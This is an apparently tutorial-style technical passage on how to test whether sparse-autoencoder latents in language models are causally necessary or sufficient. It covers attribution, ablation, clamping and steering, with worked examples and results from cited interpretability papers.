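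Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating its first choice raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating its 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times larger. In standardised units of log-probability, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 for the first latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required latents selected by attribution to come out ahead. The example therefore illustrates how the two rankings can differ, but isn't evidence of how often they do.

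### Larger edits

The gradient estimate fails when the edit is large enough. Guo and colleagues steered along each FDFI-selected direction by one, two and five times the latent's maximum observed activation. At the maximum, the measured response per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the share was 65% to 74%.

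Attribution also becomes less reliable for identifying the latent with the strongest steering response as steering gets stronger. In tests on 28 combinations of model and task, the latent with the largest attribution also had the strongest steering response in all 28 when the steps were one standard deviation of the latent's score. This fell to 16 at the maximum activation and to 5 at five times the maximum, when random choice would average 3.3. Latents intended for strong steering should therefore be tested at that strength.

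Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain where the error comes from. They study attribution patching, which applies the same first-order estimate to replacing part of an activation with its value from another prompt. For an edit δ, the leading error is

½ δ · Kδ

where K is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes. Take the readout h³ at h = 1 and add 1. The gradient predicts a rise of 3 and the second-order term adds another 3, for a total of 6. The true rise is 7.

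Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the edit. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the edited component alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting the component therefore doesn't show whether its estimate is reliable. To check reliability, they divide the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. In the h³ example the ratio is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate.

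The procedure estimates every component's effect with the gradient, flags components with a high ratio and corrects only the flagged estimates. In a test on GPT-2, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every estimate, using 28% of the compute. It also flagged a GPT-2 attention head that ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the gradient.

The correction can increase the error when edits are large. On one Pythia task, a single correction raised it from 22% to 47%, while splitting the edit into five steps reduced it to 18%. Zhang and Wang's main tests used attention heads and neurons, so their error rates may not hold for dictionary latents.

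### A cheap screen

One backward pass gives the gradient at every token position. Each latent's ablation attribution is then −zᵢ(dᵢ · ∇F), summed over positions. For a given prompt, estimating every latent's effect therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas ablating the latents one at a time takes a forward pass for each.

This makes it practical to search even a large dictionary for latents by their effects. As with any such search, researchers need to confirm the results on new prompts.

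Guo and colleagues ablated sets of up to ten latents chosen by different methods. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient. Attribution had a smaller advantage over FDFI, and the confidence interval for that advantage included zero once the researchers allowed for variation between tasks. FDFI is also observational, so some observational methods choose latents much better than others.

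A large attribution doesn't establish selectivity, necessity or sufficiency, since it estimates the effect of one edit on one readout.

Safety researchers at OpenAI already apply this kind of screen to the harmful outputs of language models, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). In earlier work, their team first selected the latents whose activations changed most after a problematic round of training.

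Correlation is still useful for finding candidates, as FDFI did in these experiments, and for showing what a latent detects, which a gradient can't do. But correlation and gradients can rank latents very differently. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), only about 12% of the latents most aligned with a truthfulness probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. A sensible procedure is to find candidates by correlation, add others with a gradient screen, and then ablate or steer the most promising ones at the intended strength.

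### Directions that reach the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask what makes a direction effective in the first place. They studied 50 concepts in four language models, using directions from linear probes and from differences between class averages rather than dictionary latents. For each concept they listed the words that express it and measured how steering changed those words' total probability. To first order, the change is the product of three factors:

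change = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the model's output changes overall when the activation moves along the direction. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in the current context. If the concept's words have total probability q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 at even odds but only 0.03 when q is 0.001. Alignment is the correlation between the change in the logits and the concept's words, so it is negative if steering favours other words instead.

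A weakness in any one factor is enough to spoil the effect of steering. In tests on ordinary web text, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

Few directions have high capacity. In a typical context, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Compared with random directions, the probes' directions had 38% more capacity, and the differences between class averages had 90% more. A probe is trained to separate examples, whether or not later layers respond to the direction it finds.

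Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They scored steered text on both fluency and how strongly it expressed the concept. The restricted probes steered better than ordinary probes, with median improvements of 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma. Their median accuracy at detecting the concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Two directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well but differ widely in how well they steer. The improvement mostly raised the probes to the level of the class-average directions, which are also observational and much simpler to compute.

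A direction that promotes a concept in one context may do little in another. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in several contexts. In most of the models, the directions for a single concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.2. When they used one context's best direction in another context, it achieved at most 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction.

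An attribution is an average over prompts, so a latent that raises the readout on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest has an attribution of zero, just like a latent that does nothing. Reporting the spread across prompts as well as the average would distinguish the two.

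## Testing a latent by removing it

Attribution estimates the effect of removing a latent, while ablation removes it and measures the effect. This makes ablation the standard test of necessity. However, a latent that carries the concept may still fail the test, and one that has little to do with the concept may pass because removing it damages the model in general.

### The procedure

For the French latent, the test has six steps.

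1. Choose inputs where the concept is present and matters. After "Le chat dort sur le", the next word depends on the language. After "La réunion commence à 9", it may be a colon in either language, so removing the latent there would show little.
2. Keep the inputs on which the intact model shows the behaviour. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used only prompts that Gemma 2 2B already answered correctly.
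3. Confirm that the latent fires. Setting it to zero does nothing where it is already zero, so silent inputs only dilute the average.
4. Run the model with and without the latent, changing nothing else.
5. Remove the latent at token positions fixed in advance.
6. Average the change in the readout and report an interval.

There are two sound ways to carry out the fourth step. With R for the readout, researchers can keep the error term and measure

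R(h) − R(h − zᵢdᵢ)

or they can compare two reconstructions:

R(ĥ) − R(ĥ − zᵢdᵢ)

Comparing R(h) with R(ĥ − zᵢdᵢ) would attribute the effect of dropping the error term to the latent. Comparing R(h) with R(h − zᵢdᵢ) keeps the error term in both runs, so it tests the latent in the model as it normally runs. If R(ĥ) is the baseline instead, the test is on a model that has already lost the part of h that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

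The choice of token positions at which to ablate a latent matters because later layers can copy information from earlier tokens. Hoang and colleagues ablated only at the last token of the prompt, while Guo and colleagues ablated at every token except the first. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about three in ten of the latents that Guo and colleagues studied had a non-negligible predicted effect on the answer but never fired at the last token, so zeroing them only there would have changed nothing.

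The interval should reflect how the prompts were built, because prompts from the same template are not independent tests. For example, Guo and colleagues estimated attribution's advantage over FDFI in standardised units. Their 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 0.60 when they resampled groups of prompts within each task, and from −0.18 to 1.44 when they also resampled the tasks.

With a minimum effect n = 0.5, a latent passes if its interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. It fails if the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10, because the effect is too small even though the interval excludes zero. An interval from −0.3 to 1.1 is inconclusive, so reporting it as a failure would be a mistake.

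### Zero or the mean

Researchers must also choose whether to replace the latent's value with zero or a reference mean. Much of the advice comes from studies of larger components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why zeroing these components is usually considered more aggressive. Their outputs are seldom zero, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. But in the image networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean.

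*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two sources of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing adds misleading information, because later layers process the replacement value as if it came from the input. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that increases the loss least. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like Munigety's, where the model must choose between two names. For the median head or MLP, the best constant caused 11% of the loss that zero caused and 33% of the loss that the mean caused. Since no constant carries any information about the input, the extra loss from using zero or the mean was due to spoofing.

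A sparse latent is different because zero is its normal value on most text. The mean can be a strange replacement value. Suppose the French latent is at 3 on French sentences and 0 on English ones, and half the reference text is French, so the mean is 1.5. In the first toy model, where each unit of the latent adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a French word, mean-ablation lowers the log-odds on French text only from 2.4 to 1.2. It also raises the log-odds on English text by 1.2. If the reference text is all French, the mean is 3 and the ablation does nothing to French text.

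Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacement values. They pair each prompt with a counterpart that differs in the property under study. In the French case, this could be an English translation. If the activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its counterpart, replacing it with v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 when the activation keeps its value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes the counterpart's value. Ahmad and colleagues apply this to neurons, but the same arithmetic works for latents. With a = 3 and a′ = 0, zeroing the French latent gives a dose of −1, which sets it to the value it has on English text. For a latent that is active on nearly everything, with a = 3 and a′ = 2, zeroing gives a dose of −5, well outside the range between its values on the two prompts.

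Zero is therefore a sensible default for a latent that is usually silent. For one that is usually active, the counterpart's value is safer.

### Two latents that do the same job

Suppose latents A and B both fire on French text, and each supplies 3 units of a signal. The behaviour, here the probability that the next word is French, is

behaviour = the smaller of 1 and total/3

| Working latents | Total | Behaviour |
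|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 1 |
| A only | 3 | 1 |
| B only | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing A alone changes nothing, and neither does removing B alone, so single ablation gives N = 0 for each latent. This shows only that the model doesn't need A while B is working, or B while A is working. Removing both takes the behaviour from 1 to 0, so the model needs at least one of them. Activating A alone on English text takes the behaviour from 0 to 1, so a steering test can detect a latent that single ablation misses. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test at twice a latent's peak activation.

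A gradient screen would also miss this pair. At a total of 6, small changes in either latent leave the behaviour at 1, so both attributions are zero.

A third latent, C, might fire on French text but contribute nothing to the behaviour. Removing C alone has no effect, but neither does removing A or B alone. Removing all three abolishes the behaviour, so joint ablation doesn't show that C is irrelevant either. Removing A first distinguishes B from C. Removing B as well then reduces the behaviour from 1 to 0, while removing C as well leaves it at 1.

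The size of the redundancy is the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't account for:

interaction = N(A and B) − N(A) − N(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

If the behaviour were total/6 instead, each removal would cost 0.5, both would cost 1, and the interaction would be zero.

The backup can also be in the error term. Suppose B's 3 units are there because the dictionary never learned B. If the test keeps the error term, removing A leaves a total of 3 and the behaviour stays at 1, so A fails. If the test compares two reconstructions without the error term, the baseline has only A's 3 units, so removing A takes the behaviour from 1 to 0 and A passes. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a physics model, keeps the error term and therefore treats its measured losses as lower bounds on how much the model relies on the ablated latents.

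Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since even a dictionary of 1,024 latents has 523,776 pairs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove a component already known to matter, then measure how much more damage removing each other component does than it did in the intact model. This takes two ablations per candidate. They also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical single-component measurements in the intact model, including activation, gradient and ablation effect.

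The main test uses attention heads in GPT-2 small and the two-name task. Removing three heads that write the correct name lowers the model's preference for that name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identifies the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than guessing. Ranking them by how much that effect grows after the first three heads are removed gives an AUROC of 0.94.

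The result depends on removing the right part first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. A researcher who has found no working latent cannot begin the test.

### Later layers that compensate

Backup components are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training. They also found that late MLP layers make the currently most likely token less likely.

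In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary training text. They found imperfect, noisy self-repair in many models. Part of it came from a small number of neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later neurons counteract a component all the time and do so less when researchers remove it, without anything new switching on. For example, suppose a latent adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the latent adds, so the net contribution is 2. Removing the latent also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2. Anyone who expected a fall of 3 would think the model had repaired the difference of 1.

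To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the dose to these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed. A component that switches on after a loss should stay flat until some threshold. Instead, the contributions followed a line:

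contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for true-or-false answers read from a single token. Whether it explains the backups in GPT-2 is less clear. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads there, and the seven that followed the line were all counterweights.

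If a constant counterweight completely cancels a latent, N = 0 is correct because the latent has no net effect on the readout. If a backup takes over when the latent is removed, N = 0 even though the latent had a working route to the readout. In the simple examples here, a second ablation distinguishes the two cases. Once the latent is gone, removing the backup does further harm, but removing the counterweight does not.

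### Significant but small effects

The largest ablation study of individual latents shows how much significance and importance can differ. Cho, Wu and colleagues, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), searched 3.9 million latents from six language models for those tied to a single word, such as "triangle", because the concept is then beyond dispute. They ablated about 26,600 of these single-word latents.

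They subtracted each single-token latent's contribution wherever it fired, kept everything else, and recorded the change in the logit of that latent's token. They skipped latents that fired at fewer than five positions. For comparison, they ablated other latents with similar average activations. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, ablating the single-token latents lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than ablating the comparison latents did.

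The effects on individual latents were often tiny.

| Kind of token | Latents | Average change in logit | Share changing it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.1 in a token's logit cuts its odds by about 10%. So for 87% of the content-noun latents, removal changed the odds by less than about 10%. Removing the average number latent cut the odds by about 41%.

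These figures don't contradict the 178 significant results, because each layer's test compares two groups of latents and doesn't show whether any particular latent matters. The share of latents that reach a minimum effect is more informative about individual latents.

The readout may also understate the effect of these latents. Cho and colleagues measured the logit of the token on which the latent fires, at the position where it fires. For a "triangle" latent, this logit reflects how strongly the model predicts another "triangle" immediately after the first, which is rarely the right continuation. If the latent mainly helps predict what follows the word, this measure would miss most of its effect.

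The opposite concern is that removing a latent might lower its token's logit almost automatically, because Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder directions resemble the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. However, the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests against comparison latents with a similar resemblance.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating latents in the first quarter, depending on the dictionary. A single threshold on the output therefore favours late latents. Early ablations disrupted the layers that followed more than late ablations did.

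Cho and colleagues also report that tokens "recover", meaning that they stay near their old rank after a latent is ablated. This happened for 96% to 98% of latents in LlamaScope, a set of public dictionaries for Llama models, and for 62% to 71% in the main Gemma 2 dictionaries. Cho and colleagues conclude that the LlamaScope latents are locally redundant.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. They converted the activation at the ablated layer directly into a ranking of tokens, and counted a recovery if the token's rank number at most doubled, as in a fall from 40th to 80th place. No later layer had run yet, so such a recovery can't be the Hydra effect. Ablating a latent that contributed nothing would also leave the rank unchanged, so the measure can't distinguish redundant latents from irrelevant ones, just as single ablation couldn't distinguish B from C. Joint ablation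 could make both distinctions.

The two readouts also give different impressions of the same latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 70% of the LlamaScope latents changed their token's final logit by more than 0.1, even though nearly all the tokens "recovered". The gap between LlamaScope and the Gemma dictionaries may be due to the different underlying models rather than the dictionaries themselves.

### Concepts split across latents

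A dictionary may also split a concept across several narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. In a related failure called absorption, a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one fires instead. For example, a latent for numbers might not fire on dates or percentages.

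A useful latent can fail a removal test if it fires on only some of the inputs that contain the concept. Suppose we test whether a latent carries punctuation, but it fires only on commas. Removing it lowers the punctuation readout by 0.9 where it fires, but only a third of the test inputs contain commas. The average effect is therefore 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5. Reporting the effect separately for inputs where the latent fires avoids averaging in the other inputs, but the result then supports a claim only about commas, not about punctuation in general.

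Researchers can test the whole concept by ablating its latents together. Hoang and colleagues did this for tasks such as Word Content, in which the prompt pairs trigger words with arbitrary labels and the model must give the label for a new list of words. They selected latents that fired on at least 90% of the examples and were consistent in this across different sets of prompts. Nine latents in a TopK dictionary met these criteria. Removing all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average.

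In a ReLU dictionary trained on the same layer of the same model, 25 latents qualified, but removing all of them left accuracy at 76.5%. Since the model was the same, the weaker result can't mean that it relied less on the information. The ReLU dictionary may have spread the information over latents that the selection missed, or left it in the error term.

Hoang and colleagues point out that a joint result doesn't show that every latent in the set is necessary. Some of the nine may be like latent C. Adding latents back one at a time, or removing each one after the others, would help identify which ones.

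### Models that cannot do the task

If a model can't do a task, removing a latent can't lower its performance much. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and removing any latent, even one that detects the concept perfectly, will probably not change that.

Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* tests how two absorption scores depend on the model's accuracy at naming a word's first letter. The first score uses gradients to estimate how often the model's answer relies on a single substitute latent instead of the main one. The second uses only each latent's contribution to the concept's direction in the activation. Dvořák varied the model's accuracy by changing the examples in the prompt. As accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the first score rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the second stayed near 0.60.

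A causal score near zero is therefore ambiguous unless the model can do the task. Dvořák also found no such absorption for capitalisation in any of 273 tokens tested on Gemma 2 9B. Inability doesn't explain this zero, because the model was 91% accurate on capitalisation, and the first-letter task gave scores of 0.017 to 0.035 at similar accuracy.

Hoang and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which avoids guesswork but introduces a bias. Accuracy on these prompts starts at 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it. Removing random sets of latents lowered it to between 92.1% and 98.7% on average, depending on the task and dictionary. A fall of a few points on filtered prompts is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent carries the concept.

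### General damage

Removing a latent can also hurt the model for reasons unrelated to the latent's apparent concept. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that removing one latent from a GPT-2 dictionary could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. However, the most damaging latents usually did not reappear when they trained another dictionary on the same activations from a different random start. Of the 50 most damaging latents, 47 had no close match in the new dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

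They trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. A dictionary can rebuild this direction with one latent that points straight along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Both solutions do equally well on the TopK training objective, so different training runs produce different combinations.

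For example, suppose a dictionary has to rebuild the activation (10, 0). Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at 6.25, do it exactly:

6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5, 3.75) + (5, −3.75) = (10, 0)

Removing the first latent changes the second number from zero to −3.75, leaving (5, −3.75). Later layers then receive a signal that neither the input nor the model produced.

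Delisle and Tan checked whether this broken cancellation causes the damage. For each of the top 50 latents, they removed only the part outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in the four models they tested. Keeping the error term wouldn't prevent the damage, because the procedure subtracts the same vector with or without it.

One of these latents could pass a test of necessity alone if it happened to fire on French text, so it should also have to meet the selectivity requirement.

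The problem is smaller in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance; 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents reappeared in another run. In the affected models, researchers can exclude latents that point partly along the dominant direction, which made up about 1% of those in use. They can also remove that direction before training the dictionary and add it back to the output. This raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

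## Testing a latent by clamping or steering it

Clamping and steering are the usual tests of sufficiency, and they can detect a latent that affects the output even when ablating latents one at a time misses it. However, a large enough intervention along almost any direction changes the output, so the strength of the intervention matters as much as the choice of latent.

### Three ways to set a latent

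As before, zᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. Write mᵢ for its largest activation over a reference dataset. Patching copies in zᵢ*, the value the latent takes on another input, called the donor. Suppose the French latent has a maximum of 6 and the donor is a French sentence where it is at 3. With c and s both equal to 1, the three edits add these multiples of dᵢ:

| Edit | New activation | Added where zᵢ = 3 (French) | Added where zᵢ = 0 (English) |
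|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | h′ = h + (c·mᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ | 3 | 6 |
| Steering | h′ = h + s·mᵢ·dᵢ | 6 | 6 |
| Patching | h′ = h + (zᵢ* − zᵢ)dᵢ | 0 | 3 |

Clamping shows how the model behaves when the latent is fixed at one level for every input. Steering shows how behaviour changes when a constant amount is added to the latent's own activation. Patching shows whether the actual difference in the latent's activation between two inputs accounts for some of the difference in behaviour. Patching is the mildest of the three because the latent stays within its natural range.

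Patching also has a natural control, which is to write the same donor value into other latents with similar firing rates. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this when they patched PolarBERT's latents.

### Clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In the most famous demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not. The researchers had labelled these latents using text that activates them but ran the clamps on prompts that do not, so the labels correctly predicted effects that had not been used to choose them.

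Templeton and colleagues applied each clamp at every token position and kept the error term. Interesting results usually required values outside the latent's observed range. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the latent's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that such large values are necessary because related latents normally activate together, whereas a clamp raises only one of them.

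The researchers also compared latents with directions built from one or two labelled examples. In seven cases where a latent had steered the model successfully, the simpler direction worked about as well in two and failed in five. Choosing only cases where latents had already worked biases the comparison in their favour, and the results do not show how often a latent's label predicts the effect of clamping it.

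### Sign and token position

One of Sonnet's latents fires on errors in computer code. Clamping it high on correct code made the model predict an error message. Clamping it far below zero on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. These opposite effects together are better evidence than either alone, because a clamp that merely damages the model is unlikely to produce both. However, the encoder never outputs a negative number, so a negative clamp gives the latent a value it never takes on its own.

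Matching a latent to a concept doesn't always show which direction to steer it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* matches latents to concepts by the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so a latent that points directly away from a concept counts as a match. In one check, the matching direction had a weight of −0.82. Pushing the latent upwards, which was the wrong direction, drove the toy model's output into the range that its final ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the latent worked.

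This can easily happen in language models too. Guo and colleagues steered along the directions with the largest probe coefficients, and the coefficient had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of latent-task pairs, depending on the model. The sign of the effect can also change from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

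Which token positions are steered can also decide the result. Danilov and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. Steering with some latents made the model drop its character and respond as the assistant, commenting on how it would play the part. In longer conversations this happened only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn, so a test that steered only the model's replies would have rejected these latents.

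### Dose and coherence

Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because "the maximum" has two meanings. Templeton and colleagues use the latent's own maximum over a dataset, while *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest activation of any latent on the current token. If the French latent's own maximum is 6 and the largest activation on the current token is 20, "twice the maximum" means 12 under the first definition and 40 under the second.

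Whatever unit the dose is measured in, researchers should try several doses and check at each one that the text still makes sense. As an invented example, suppose they steer a model with the French latent on 100 English prompts. They decide in advance that the latent passes if, at some dose, the share of completions that are both French and coherent rises by at least 50 percentage points and at least 90% of all completions stay coherent.

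| Dose (× maximum) | French | Coherent | French and coherent | French and coherent, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 98% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 24% | 96% | 23% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 92% | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 90% | 31% | 24% | 2% |
| 10 | 97% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The latent passes at a dose of 2, but a researcher who tried only a dose of 1 would have failed it. At a dose of 10, counting French words would have given a 97% success rate, although nearly all the text resembled "le le le le".

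The pass rule has to include the share of completions that are coherent, because dropping the incoherent ones before scoring is not enough. At a dose of 5, 24 of the 31 coherent completions (77%) are French, compared with 72% at a dose of 2, even though most completions at a dose of 5 are incoherent.

The response can also fall and rise as the dose increases. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends sweeping the dose and sorting the response into three types: monotonic, breakdown, and "mode switch", in which the original effect fades but the text stays coherent. A response counts as a mode switch if the expected behaviour falls at least 30 points below its peak at a dose where under 10% of the text is degenerate and the text is still reasonably likely under the unsteered model. Testing only at that dose would make the latent look ineffective.

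The random direction in the last column matters because strong steering often changes the output even when the direction is random. Danilov and colleagues steered at plus and minus twice a latent's peak activation. A latent passed if a language model judge found a consistent change in at least 10 of 12 outputs, in at least two of six groups of prompts. They also tested 50 random directions of similar strength at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed. However, none of these random directions brought back the assistant in the middle of a role-play. Finding the change that the label predicted is therefore much better evidence than finding just any consistent change, which is very weak evidence at this strength.

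### AxBench

Steering worked less well in systematic comparisons than in the Sonnet demonstrations. Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer four models towards simple topics on open-ended prompts, such as the opening of a haiku. Editing latents worked inconsistently and often made the text less coherent, so asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. They attribute part of the problem to incorrect automated labels.

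A larger test, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at each of four layers. The researchers took the concepts from automated descriptions of the latents. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2, separately, on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

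| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to correlational criteria. Choosing latents by how well they separate labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

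These averages don't show that most latents are inert, because a latent with a wrong label scores badly even if it has a strong effect of another kind. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. The average also depends on the edit. It was 0.165 in their main tests, which added the decoder direction, and 0.088 when they clamped the latents instead. Some latents would presumably pass under one edit and fail under the other.

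### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the AxBench result largely on the choice of latents. To separate latents that mainly track the input from those that mainly promote particular output words, they first apply the logit lens, which projects each latent's decoder direction directly onto the model's vocabulary. They keep the 20 tokens each latent promotes most.

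The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that appear among these 20 tokens:

input score = (top triggering tokens that are on the list) / (top triggering tokens)

This needs only stored activations, so it is a correlational measure. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent by ten times the largest activation on the token. They then find whichever token on the list now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

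output score = (1 − r/V)p after steering − (1 − r/V)p before steering

If a listed token becomes the top prediction with probability 0.8, the score is about 0.8. The second term is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one forward pass per latent is enough.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both, and few latents in any layer scored high on both.

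One latent in layer 8 has a high input score, 0.82, but an output score of only 0.000005. Its list consists of variants of "primary". Steering it at low and medium strength had no effect that the researchers counted. At high strength, the continuation of "She saw a" collapsed into "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

A latent in layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right steering strength, the model wrote of a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess", but at high strength it repeated "hair".

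Raising the "primary" latent gave later layers something like the activation that follows the word "primary", and the model predicted what usually comes after that word. Counting the word "primary" would not detect this effect. Steering with a latent whose top token was "contact" likewise produced the word "lenses". Such latents may have a causal effect on a different readout, but text that has already collapsed is poor evidence of one.

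In steered text, words from a latent's list appeared about 0.5 to 0.6 times per completion on average. Among latents with an output score above 0.9, they appeared 1.1 to 1.4 times. This result is partly circular, because the score and the readout use the same list. AxBench is a better test, since its judge works from the description of the concept. On the instruction-tuned 9B model, the scores were:

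| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and by a factor of 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered scores with the lower unfiltered scores that Wu and colleagues reported, rather than with their own unfiltered scores. Prompting scored above 1.07 at both layers.

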